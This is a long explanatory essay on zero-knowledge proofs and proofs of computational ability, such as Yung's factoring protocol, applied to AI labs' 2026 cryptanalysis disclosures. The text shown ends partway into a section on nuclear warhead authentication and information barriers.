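# Cryptographic methods for proving a capability without disclosing it

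## Why prove a capability without revealing it, and what does cryptography offer?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s as a building block for other protocols. Researchers have since adapted it for other uses, including inspecting nuclear warheads, reporting software flaws and testing AI models that their owners keep hidden. In each case, someone wants to convince others of something about a secret but stands to lose by revealing it.

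Governments run into the problem with secret weapons and intelligence methods. Suppose a state has found a hidden way into the computers that run a rival's ports, and wants to make the rival lift a blockade by threatening to close the ports. If it keeps quiet, the rival has no new reason to lift the blockade. If it only announces that it can close the ports, the rival may think it is bluffing, since a state without such access could say the same. It could show evidence, such as a file copied from the port authority's computers, but the rival's engineers may use the file to work out where the intruder got in, and the threat ends once they repair the flaw. They may also learn a technique that they can use themselves.

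Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe this problem for what they call clandestine capabilities. A method of disabling missiles through their software may stop working altogether once the enemy learns of it, whereas a new tank would still work. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union did so, and the United States needed years to regain part of the ability. Green and Long suggest deception as a partial solution. A state can show its rival what a weapon does while misleading it about how the weapon works, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Cryptographic proof also aims to show what a capability does while hiding how it works, but in a way that lets a hostile and sceptical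 rival check the evidence and doesn't rely on the rival believing a lie.

### Sealing a message: hashes and commitments

Many of these methods use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *SHA-3 Standard* (2015) defines a hash function as one that takes a string of bits and returns an output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA3-256, for example, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or a whole library. A hash function is cryptographic if nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given digest (preimage resistance) or two different messages with the same digest (collision resistance).

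Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than digests. With 256-bit digests, anyone who hashed 2^130 random messages would almost certainly find one, but that number has forty digits, and no computer will hash that many messages. According to the University of New Mexico's lecture slides *Intro to Cryptography and Cryptocurrencies*, people have found faster ways to find collisions for some hash functions, and nobody has proved that any hash function is free of such shortcuts. People trust a hash function because many attempts to break it have failed.

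Publishing a message's digest lets everyone check the message when it is revealed later, but it does not hide a message that readers can guess. If a forecaster fixes a prediction of a coin toss by publishing the hash of the word "heads", a reader can hash "heads" and "tails", compare the results with the published hash, and learn the prediction at once. The same attack works on a date, a name from a list of fifty companies, or anything else that a reader can enumerate.

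The solution is to add a long random value, called the key. The forecaster hashes the message and key together and publishes only the result, which cryptographers call a commitment. A reader who suspects the message is "heads" would also have to guess the key to check, which is infeasible if the key is 256 random bits. To open the commitment, the forecaster publishes the message and key, and anyone can recompute the hash. A commitment must be hiding, meaning that it gives no usable clue to the message, and binding, meaning that its owner cannot later open it to a different message.

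Vadhan (2007) notes in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* that a commitment can be either hiding or binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but not both. If only one message fits a given commitment, an opponent with unlimited time can find it by trying every message and key. If several messages fit, an owner with unlimited time can find a second one and switch to it. At least one of the two guarantees therefore depends on a computation taking too long to carry out.

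A commitment alone also proves very little. The sealed message could be gibberish, and nobody can tell until the owner opens it, which reveals the secret. Proving something about a message while it stays sealed requires another tool.

### Proof as a conversation

Anyone who reads an ordinary mathematical proof can check it and then use it to convince others, so the reader learns far more than that the theorem is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks the prover unpredictable questions and accepts a very small risk of error. The paper likened these to proofs "explained in class", where listeners interrupt with questions, and contrasted them with proofs that can be written down in a book.

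A common classroom example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. In Maino's University of Bristol lecture notes, *Zero-knowledge Proofs*, the verifier is a red-green colour-blind friend who doubts that the balls differ. The prover wants to convince the friend that they do, without revealing which is which. The friend shows one ball, hides it, and then shows either the same ball or the other one. The prover has to say whether the friend switched.

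If the balls differ, a prover with normal sight answers correctly every time. If they are identical, the prover can only guess, and is right with probability 1/2. The friend can therefore repeat the test until the remaining doubt is small enough. A prover who is guessing passes two rounds with probability 1/4, five with probability 1/32, ten with probability 1/1,024, and twenty with probability below one in a million.

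Cryptographers require two properties of any interactive proof, and the game has both. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement will convince an honest verifier. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false statement accepted except with a small probability that the parties can calculate in advance. Vadhan's definition requires only that the verifier accept true statements at least two times in three and false ones at most one time in three, because repeating the proof and taking a majority vote pushes both error rates towards zero.

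Soundness is useful to parties who distrust each other because the verifier need not trust the prover or know anything about how it works, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) explain in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of their paper. The verifier only has to trust its own coin tosses. If the prover could predict when the friend will switch, the game would be worthless.

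Some systems are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while others, called arguments, are sound only against a prover who cannot carry out certain very long computations. The difference doesn't matter in practice for most commercial purposes. It can matter when the prover claims a secret breakthrough in computing, because the verifier doesn't know how powerful that prover is.

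The game also shows how easily people read more into a proof than it establishes. *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell*, a handout from Columbia University's mathematics department, presents the same game as proof that the prover knows which ball is red and which is green. But a prover who could see that the balls differ without knowing the names of the colours would also pass every round, as would a colour-blind prover who had spotted a scratch on one ball. The game is evidence only that the prover can tell the two balls apart. Concluding that the prover can do so by colour requires assuming that the balls are otherwise identical.

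### The simulator

The third property is zero knowledge, which means that the verifier learns nothing. This is hard to define exactly, but the ball game illustrates the intuition. The friend already knows whether a switch took place, so the friend learns nothing new from the prover's correct answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition, and in 1985 they illustrated it with a crime reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer. If the reporter could make up the conversations that the call would produce, with the right probabilities, there is no point in calling. If a made-up conversation comes out right with probability 1/4, the officer may reveal something, but no more than two bits of information. If that probability is tiny, the officer reveals a lot and the reporter should call.

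A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, called the simulator, can take only the statement being proved and produce transcripts that nobody can feasibly distinguish from those of real conversations. A verifier who could have produced a convincing transcript alone gains nothing from the real one. In the ball game, the simulator only has to toss a coin, write down "switched" or "not switched", and enter the matching answer beside it.

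The 1989 paper defines "distinguish" precisely by imagining a judge who receives samples and must decide whether they are real or simulated. In the strictest version of the definition, real and simulated records have exactly the same probability distribution, so no judge can do better than guess. A weaker version allows small differences that a judge with unlimited time but a limited number of samples could not use to tell them apart. The weakest version, which is the usual one in practice, also limits the judge's computing time.

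The definition has to cover verifiers who cheat. Suppose the colour-blind friend shows one of the two balls and then, instead of the other, a third ball from a pocket. The friend learns from the prover's answer whether the third ball is the same colour as the first, which the friend could not have found out alone. Goldwasser and colleagues found the same leak in a numerical version of the game, in which the prover wants to show that a number y is not a square in arithmetic that wraps round at some large number x. The verifier sends either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and the prover says which. A prover who can recognise squares always answers correctly if y is not a square, but can only guess if y is a square, because both kinds of number are then squares. An honest verifier learns nothing, because it built each number itself. A dishonest one could send 42 and learn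 from the answer whether it is a square, which nobody knew how to work out quickly without the factors of x.

A proof that leaks nothing to a verifier who follows the rules is honest-verifier zero-knowledge. Full zero knowledge requires a simulator for every strategy a verifier might use. Goldwasser and colleagues built more careful protocols for squares and non-squares that meet this standard. Between hostile states, only full zero knowledge is of much use, unless something else forces the verifier to follow the rules.

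### Blum's locked boxes

The early examples concerned special questions about numbers. Then Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, the method extends to every statement in the class NP, which is roughly every statement with a written proof that a computer can check quickly. Manuel Blum, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented the result to mathematicians at their international congress in 1986. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987), based on that talk, explains how someone can prove that they have a proof of a theorem without showing any of it.

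Blum's main example is a network of points with lines between some of them. A Hamilton cycle is a round trip along the lines that visits every point exactly once. In a large network, such a trip may be very hard to find, though anyone can check one quickly. The prover wants to prove that they know a Hamilton cycle without revealing the route.

Take a network of five points, far too small to be secure but enough to show the steps. In secret, the prover shuffles the points into five boxes at random. The prover then prepares ten more boxes, one for each pair of the first five, and puts a 1 inside if a line joins the two points in question and a 0 if not. All fifteen boxes go to the verifier, locked. The verifier tosses a coin and makes one of two requests:

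- Open everything. The verifier checks that the boxes hold a faithful, shuffled copy of the network.
- Open only the five pair boxes that make up the cycle. The verifier checks that each contains a 1 and that together they form a round trip through all five points. The boxes with the names of the points stay shut.

The prover then reshuffles and they repeat the process. A prover who knows no cycle can pack a true copy of the network and fail when the verifier asks for the cycle, or pack a false network with an easy cycle and fail when the verifier asks to see everything. Either way, the chance of cheating without being caught is 1/2 per round and at most 1/2^k over k rounds. The digital version uses commitments instead of boxes.

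Neither answer reveals the route by itself. The full opening shows a randomly shuffled copy of a network the verifier already has, and the partial opening shows a random loop through unlabeled points. Both answers about the same set of boxes would together reveal the route, but the verifier never gets both.

In Blum's simulator, the verifier plays both parts. As prover, it tosses a coin to decide whether to lock a true copy of the network or a bare loop in the boxes. As verifier, it then chooses which request to make. Because the boxes are locked, that choice cannot depend on their contents, so the request matches what is inside half the time. When it doesn't match, the verifier erases the round and starts over. Each round takes two attempts on average, and the remaining record looks like one from a real exchange.

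A simulator can produce a convincing record without knowing the cycle, but a fraud cannot use the same method to fool a live verifier. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on the technique, explains that the simulator can rewind the verifier and try again, while a real prover has only one try at each question. It compares rewinding to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, which then carries on with no trace of the abandoned attempt.

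The order of events matters for the same reason. Blum warned that he did not know how to prove the protocol zero-knowledge if the prover hands over the boxes for all k rounds at once and the verifier makes all its requests together. The simulator would then have to guess all k requests at once, and its chance of success would be only 1/2^k, the same as a bluffer's chance of fooling the verifier.

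Blum closed with a much more general claim. If a theorem has a proof in a standard formal system, a prover who has that proof can mechanically convert it into an interactive one. The verifier then learns only that the prover has a proof within a stated length limit. The result also applies outside mathematics, to any claim of the form "I have a piece of data that passes this test", provided that a computer can run the test in reasonable time.

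A convinced verifier cannot use the transcript to convince anyone else, because the verifier could have forged it. This might suit a state that wants to persuade one rival privately, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to persuade the public. The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which Maino also describes, in which the prover computes the verifier's questions by hashing its own commitments. Nobody can steer the output of a good hash, so the questions are as good as random, and the prover can publish a single document that anyone can check. Ten rounds are enough when a live verifier asks the questions, but a cheating prover working alone could prepare a thousand or so sets of commitments and publish one whose questions it can answer. Published proofs therefore need to make the chance of successful cheating so small that no feasible number of retries would help.

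### A fact, a secret and an ability

"This fact is true", "I hold this secret" and "I can do this kind of thing" are different claims, and a proof of one may leave the others open. The colour-blind friend at first wanted to know only a fact, that the balls differ. Often, proving a fact is useless. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes, so a proof that some large number has prime factors adds no information. It may still be worth proving that the prover knows those factors.

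Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. The idea goes back to Goldwasser and colleagues, but *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge*, by Bellare and Goldreich, found the common definitions unsatisfactory and supplied a new one. Roughly, a machine "knows" a secret if someone with full control over the machine could extract the secret from it. The test again involves rewinding, this time of the prover. In Blum's protocol, a prover who answers both requests about the same boxes reveals the shuffle and the shuffled cycle, which together give the route. A prover who could reliably answer either request must therefore already have had the route.

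The Schnorr protocol, which Maino works through in full, shows the same thing in a line of algebra. The prover's secret is a number x, tied to a public value from which nobody can feasibly compute it. In each run the prover picks a random r and commits to it, the verifier sends a random challenge c, and the prover replies with s = r + c·x, in arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime. The verifier can check s against the public values. One reply reveals nothing about x, because r masks it, but anyone with two replies to different challenges for the same r can compute x = (s − s′)/(c − c′). For example, if the arithmetic wraps round at 101, with x = 17 and r = 40, the challenge 3 gives the reply 91 and the challenge 5 gives 24. The replies differ by −67, which is the same as 34, and dividing by 2, the difference between the challenges, gives 17. An honest prover never reuses r, so no real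 verifier can do this. To show that the prover knows x, it is enough that the calculation is possible in principle for any prover who can answer two challenges.

Knowing a secret is different from having a skill. Someone who proves that they know the factors of one large number may have made that number by multiplying two primes, which takes no skill at factoring. To prove the skill, they have to factor new numbers chosen by someone else. *Proving Computational Ability* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) extended the theory of proofs of knowledge to cover such claims. For the state with a way into its rival's ports, the fact is that the port software has a flaw, the secret is a working method of exploiting it, and the ability is being able to find another method once the rival has repaired the flaw. A state that bought its only method from a broker could prove that it holds the secret, but it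 would have no way in after the repair.

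## Can an ability be proved without showing the method?

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (Yung, 1990), first presented at a conference in 1989, describes a way to prove an ability without showing the method. It opens with a scenario in which the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, announces that it has found a fast way to factor large numbers. RSA, one of the main systems for encrypting messages and signing documents, is secure only as long as nobody can do that. Cryptographers would demand to see the algorithm, and the agency would refuse because it would be top secret. Yung's procedure would let the agency prove that it can factor large numbers while disclosing nothing about how it does so.

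Yung had two uses in mind. Someone who breaks a widely used cipher could persuade its users to replace it without showing criminals how to break it. A dealer in decryption machines could let customers test one without being able to use the test to read real messages.

In December 2026 two AI companies were in much the same position as Yung's NSA. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and the real NSA had already urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), the companies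 are withholding their methods, and the NSA's warning named no algorithm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system. Nobody has shared the discovery with Mozilla, so it is planning its own transition based on what others have said.

Blum's method, which lets someone prove that they have a proof of a theorem, could in principle help. The prover would write a formal proof that its algorithm is correct and fast, then convince the verifier that this proof exists. But writing that proof requires knowing the algorithm. Yung wanted a method that would also work for a prover who has only a sealed machine that takes in numbers and returns their factors, so he tested what the prover can do.

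### Factoring on demand

The obvious way to test whether a prover can factor large numbers is for the verifier to multiply two large primes and ask the prover to find them. A correct answer is good evidence of the ability, but giving it is dangerous for the prover. A dishonest verifier could instead send a number from a bank's public key, then use the prover's answer to read the bank's messages and forge its signature.

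Yung's protocol has three steps:

1. The verifier draws a random number whose factors it knows, and sends the number to the prover.
2. The verifier proves in zero knowledge that it knows the factors.
3. The prover proves in zero knowledge that it knows them too.

They repeat this with fresh numbers, and the verifier accepts if every proof succeeds.

In step 2, the verifier must prove that it knows the factors of the number it sent. This stops it from using the prover to factor numbers it can't factor itself. If it sends the bank's number, it can't give the proof, and the prover stops. Zero knowledge in this step also protects the verifier, since a bluffing prover could otherwise read the factors from the proof and repeat them back.

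Step 3 is not enough protection on its own, because a dishonest verifier would still learn whether the prover can factor the bank's number, even without seeing the factors. If the prover's method works only on some numbers, a verifier could send one after another and learn which ones it can factor. With other kinds of problem, the leak can be worse, because the prover's answer may reveal whether a solution exists at all.

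For the proofs in steps 2 and 3, Yung used an earlier protocol by Martin Tompa and Heather Woll, which relies on a link between factors and square roots. For example, 77 is 7 × 11. In arithmetic that wraps round at 77, the numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 all square to 23. Someone who knows the factors can find all four roots. For a large number, finding a root without the factors is as hard as factoring.

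So one party can test the other by sending a square and asking for a root. But showing the root would reveal the factors to the questioner half the time. If the questioner made 23 by squaring 10 modulo 77 and received 32 in reply, it could subtract 10 from 32 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. It would learn nothing new from a reply of 10 or 67. The party being tested therefore only proves in zero knowledge that it knows a root. The questioner first has to prove that it knows one too, so it can't send a number that isn't a square and learn something from the response.

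Yung's protocol hides the method, but like any zero-knowledge proof it reveals the statement being proved, which includes the problem and the size of the numbers. Even that can be sensitive. In November 2026, before the companies' joint statement, rumours circulated that AI had made factoring far easier (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). A company that ran the protocol for factoring then would have confirmed the rumour and shown attackers which problem to work on.

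### How much twenty correct answers prove

Yung treated the exchange as a statistical test. Suppose a prover without the claimed ability can factor at most half of the numbers the verifier draws. Its chance of passing twenty rounds in a row is then at most about one in a million, as in the game with the two balls. For large numbers, a bluffer's chance should be far lower, because cryptographers assume that known methods can factor only a tiny fraction of them in reasonable time.

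Yung also considered an easier test, which a prover passes by factoring at least three-quarters of the numbers. A prover with a success rate of one half has at most an e^(−k/16) chance of passing, where k is the number of rounds. By that bound, 222 rounds are enough to bring the chance below one in a million.

Twenty successes do not show that the prover can factor every number of that size. A prover who can factor nine in ten of them passes twenty rounds about 12% of the time, and the verifier would need 132 rounds to reduce that chance to one in a million. The number of rounds needed depends on which weaker ability the verifier wants to rule out.

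For the method to work, the verifier must also be able to generate random problems along with their solutions, or at least prove that it drew them fairly. The problems must be hard on average, since a test made of mostly easy problems shows little. Factoring meets both conditions if the verifier chooses the numbers well. Numbers picked at random make poor tests because half of them are even, but anyone can quickly multiply two large random primes, and as far as the public knows, nobody can quickly factor the product. Yung also gives decrypting RSA messages and computing discrete logarithms, another standard hard problem in cryptography, as examples.

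The ability to find flaws in port software is much harder to test this way. The verifier would need a supply of realistic programs with flaws that it knows about and the prover doesn't, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Challenge problems for AI systems have the same difficulty.

The size of the numbers matters even with factoring. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used its model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, which Newsroom America attributes to well-coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm. A test with numbers of that size might show only that the prover has a lot of computers. The NSA would have to factor larger numbers, or meet a deadline that known methods cannot.

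### Attacks that nobody can carry out

Some important cryptographic discoveries give their owners no ability they could demonstrate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. Yung's test would work only for a weakened version of one of them.

That attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. A signer uses a private key to sign documents, and others check the signatures with the matching public key. The attack recovers the private key from the public key. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make this easier, and the model found the symmetry in about 60 hours of work. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected number of steps in an attack from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about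 67 million. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, noted that the attack on this version runs in a few hours.

A verifier could therefore test the ability by generating fresh HAWK-256 keys, proving that it knows the private keys, and asking the prover to prove the same. It should also set a deadline, because a prover with enough computers could otherwise pass using the old attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, regards even that attack's 2^64 steps as within practical reach.

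But HAWK-256 was only a practice target. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 were the versions meant for use, as The Hacker News (2026) explained. By Aumasson's account, the attack lowers the security of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, which still leaves far too many steps for anyone to carry out. A prover who knew the attack would therefore fail the first round at that size. Even so, HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026).

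The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack works on a weakened version with seven rounds, and it is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Nobody can run it, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. The only way to check the result is to follow the reasoning, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

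To prove this result without revealing it, the company would have to use Blum's method and write a formal proof of how many steps the attack takes. Cryptanalysts seldom write such proofs. Aumasson complains that too many papers in the field use their own notation and terminology for fundamentally the same thing, and agrees with Anthropic's researchers that the field should formalise its techniques.

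An attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, was much easier for Anthropic to check, because its researchers could choose a random key and see whether the attack recovered it. This is a test of ability in which the same company is both prover and verifier.

### Defining an ability

Yung's conclusion that the prover has special power rests on the assumption that ordinary computers would fail the test. In work completed in 1992 and formally published in 2011, Bellare and Goldreich defined a proof of ability without assuming that the problems are hard.

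Their definition uses an extractor, like the one in the definition of a proof of knowledge. The extractor is a program that can put questions to the prover and rewind it but cannot look inside. Someone gives the extractor fresh problems to solve. If it can solve them with the prover's help, then the prover has the ability, whatever is going on inside it. The extractor has to finish within an expected number of steps of at most

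|x|^c / (p − κ)

Here x identifies the family of problems, for example by giving the public key of an encryption system, and |x| is its length in bits. The constant c is the same for every prover and every x, so |x|^c grows only moderately as the problems get larger. The probability that this prover convinces the verifier is p. The error the test allows is κ (kappa), and the definition gives no guarantee about a prover whose p is no higher than κ.

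If |x|^c is one unit of work and κ is zero, the extractor needs at most one unit with a prover who always convinces the verifier, and up to 100 units with a prover who succeeds one time in a hundred. If κ is instead 1%, a prover who succeeds 1.1% of the time is barely above the threshold, and the extractor may need up to 1,000 units. The formula treats ability as a matter of degree, whereas Yung's test is pass or fail.

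Bellare and Goldreich show that even a test with a single question can meet the definition with κ equal to zero. The verifier scrambles a random string with a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and accepts if the prover recovers the string. The extractor can make some use of any prover that has some chance of passing. But the verifier can't tell from one correct answer whether p is 1 or 1/10, so it still needs repetition for that, as in Yung's test. The one-question test also isn't zero-knowledge, because the verifier may get an answer it didn't already have.

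Bellare and Goldreich distinguish solving from "strongly solving". In the weaker sense, the extractor needs to solve only one problem from a list, while in the stronger sense it has to solve the one it is given. A state that can break half of all keys can solve problems in the weaker sense, because it can skip the keys it can't break. If its rival has just one important key, only the stronger sense matters.

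Both senses depend on how the verifier draws its problems. Some numbers are easy to factor because their two prime factors lie close together. For example, 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives 83 × 97. A prover who knew only this trick would pass every round if the verifier's software chose neighbouring primes, but would fail on almost any real key. Bellare and Goldreich thought this dependence inevitable. They defined a "distribution-free" version, in which the same verifier and extractor work with any source of random problems, but each run still shows an ability only on problems from the source in use.

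The definition also covers proofs of knowledge, which are the special case where the source always produces the same problem. For example, someone who proves that they know the factors of a particular number proves only that they can factor that number.

Without the hardness assumption, the verifier has to judge how hard the problems are. If they are easy, the extractor can solve them without help, so every prover who passes has the ability as defined, and the claim is true but unimpressive. The definition also does not distinguish between sources of the ability. A prover could pass by using a new algorithm, a quantum computer or many ordinary ones, or by forwarding each problem to an ally who solves it. A verifier who cares about the difference needs other evidence.

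### The same proof in five messages

Yung's protocol is slow, because each round contains two zero-knowledge proofs that themselves take many rounds. Okamoto, Chaum and Ohta, in *Direct Zero Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power in Five Rounds*, replaced them with a short exchange of commitments:

1. The prover picks a random string r and sends a commitment to it.
2. The verifier sends a problem that it has already solved.
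3. The prover solves the problem and sends a commitment to the solution, using a second random string s as the key. It also sends r and s combined bit by bit, so that anyone who later learns r can work out s.
4. The verifier sends its own solution.
5. If the two solutions match, the prover opens the commitment to r. The verifier works out s and checks that the prover had committed to the right solution.

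The prover cannot have copied the verifier's solution, because it committed to its own before seeing the verifier's. An honest verifier sees only a solution it already had. A verifier that sent a bank's number without knowing its solution would have nothing to send in the fourth message, and the prover would stop without revealing its solution.

The extractor needs the string r, although the prover could seal the solution and open it at the end without r. The extractor first plays the game with a problem whose solution it knows, and learns r. It then rewinds the prover to just after the first message and sends a problem it cannot solve itself. The prover seals the solution, and the extractor unseals it with r. Anyone who controlled the prover could therefore use it to solve new problems, as a proof of ability requires.

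The parties can run many problems side by side and still exchange only five messages. In Blum's protocol, doing so would force the simulator to guess every request in advance. Here the simulator instead seals meaningless strings, waits for the verifier to send its solutions, then rewinds and seals those solutions. If a problem has several solutions, the prover seals all of them, so the method works only if there are not too many.

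### Convincing one party or everyone

Suppose the NSA runs Yung's protocol with a bank, and the bank gives a newspaper the transcript. The transcript should not convince the newspaper, because the bank chose the numbers and knew their factors, so it could have written both sides of the conversation. Even a reporter who watched the whole exchange could not rule out that the bank had given the NSA the factors beforehand. To be convinced, a person has to choose the numbers or trust whoever did.

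Similarly, if the agency convinced a foreign government, that government could not use the transcript to persuade its allies or its own parliament. The allies and the parliament would need their own sessions with the prover.

Private sessions are a poor way to warn the millions of people who use a broken cipher. A proof published with the Fiat–Shamir transform could reach them all, but the prover could no longer control who is convinced. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes how Google chose to publish a proof while withholding a result in quantum computing.

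A published test of factoring needs some redesign, because the numbers would have to come from a hash. Nobody knows the factors of such a number if it is large, so no verifier can take Yung's second step. The step is also less necessary, because nobody could have chosen the number to match a bank's key. But these numbers often have small factors, and the prover could try many inputs and publish only the numbers it could factor easily. A convincing demonstration would have to fix the inputs in advance and include many numbers.

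### When the prover's strength is unknown

Arguments are sound only against a prover with limited computing power, so they are awkward to use when the prover claims exceptional power. If the claim is true, the verifier has less reason to believe that the prover can't do the computations needed to cheat.

Yung saw this problem in the second step, where the verifier proves that it knows the factors. If the encryption protecting that proof also relies on factoring, a prover who can factor can decrypt it. More generally, the verifier doesn't know what the prover can decrypt. Yung's solution was to hide the verifier's secrets so that no amount of computing could reveal them. This makes the proof an argument, which an extremely powerful verifier could fake, but that is acceptable because the verifier has only ordinary computers.

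For the third step, Yung thought that an argument would also suffice in the other direction, because a prover who has the claimed power will follow the protocol and a prover who lacks it cannot break the cryptography. But this overlooks a prover who has a different power from the one it claims. A state might be unable to factor but have secretly learned to open commitments to any value it likes. In a version of the five-message protocol that relies on such commitments, it could pass every round without factoring anything by committing to an arbitrary value, waiting for the verifier to send the solution, and then opening the commitment to that solution.

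The discoveries of 2026 make such a prover easier to imagine. The December statement showed that two companies had each found weaknesses, unknown to the public, in widely used cryptography. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports another Anthropic result, a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, though both standards remain secure against it.

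Hash functions look safer. Aumasson argued in July that language models would break none of the established schemes. The December disclosures put that prediction in doubt for public-key systems, but the argument was strongest for ciphers and hash functions, whose designers try to remove any mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit. Aumasson made an exception for hash functions that do have such structure, including Poseidon, which some zero-knowledge systems use. Anthropic has reported attacks on Poseidon that improve on earlier ones by less than a factor of ten.

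A verifier that doesn't know how much computing power the prover has can avoid these worries by insisting on a proof that is sound against any prover. Okamoto and colleagues' protocol is such a proof if it uses commitments that no amount of computing can reopen to a different value, and an argument if it uses commitments whose contents no amount of computing can reveal. No commitment can have both properties, so in the proof the prover's secrecy depends on the limits of the verifier's computing power. In an ability test this poses little risk to an honest prover, because the committed values are mostly solutions that the verifier already has. The exception is a verifier that sends a bank's number, keeps the commitments to its factors when the prover stops, and opens them years later with better computers.

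A published proof is easier to fake, because a cheating prover working alone can retry as often as its computers allow. A government that suspects its rival of a secret breakthrough in computing therefore gets better evidence by asking the questions itself.

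## How can an inspector confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design?

In nuclear arms control, the secret is the design of a physical object, not a piece of data as in Blum's and Yung's proofs. A state that has agreed to destroy some of its warheads must convince a rival's inspector that the objects it hands over are real warheads. But it won't let the inspector look inside, because the design could help the rival improve its own weapons or help another country build its first.

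The United States and Russia have so far avoided this problem by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to recognise, and assuming an agreed number of warheads for each (Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*). The last treaty to use this method, New START, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their strategic arms for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). In September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

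A new treaty may also cover warheads in storage and short-range, or tactical, weapons. Perry and Zhukov (2025) note in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* that past treaties left tactical weapons outside formal verification. A stored warhead sits in a container, not on a missile that an inspector can count. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle 500 stored warheads, the state could hand over 500 containers with something else inside and keep the warheads. The inspector therefore has to check that each object is what the state says it is, which specialists call authentication. Authentication can't show whether the state has more warheads hidden elsewhere.

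### Attributes and templates

An inspector can authenticate a warhead by measuring a few properties, or attributes, that the parties have agreed every warhead should have. Russian scientists built such a system with help from two American weapons laboratories and demonstrated it in 2009. As Yan and Glaser describe, it checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether it had less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want.

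But the owner of the warheads, or host, also knows the list. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, that once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will succeed. For example, the US government has said publicly that 4 kg of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. If a warhead contained that much, the host could remove almost half and still pass all three tests. A higher threshold would make this harder but would reveal more about the warhead to the inspector.

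The other approach is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps after picking it at random from a deployed missile. The comparison usually relies on the distinctive gamma rays that plutonium and uranium give off. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, that compares only 16 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energy. Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, has used an earlier version since 1994 to check the identity of plutonium components.

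Yan and Glaser consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. A fake has to match the template in everything the system measures. The parties also don't need to agree on how much plutonium a warhead should contain. But the fingerprint reveals something about the design, so it is secret too.

### The information barrier

With either method, a detector has to record data that the inspector must not see. The usual solution is an information barrier, a box of electronics that analyses the measurements and shows only a green or a red light. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) observe that a barrier both sides could trust would amount to a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector would learn only whether the object passed.

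The host fears that a hidden circuit in the box might store the measurements or send them out by a route the host hasn't thought of. The inspector fears that the host, who usually supplies the box, has rigged it to show green for an object that isn't a warhead. The inspector generally can't examine the box after it has measured a warhead, because it has handled secret data.

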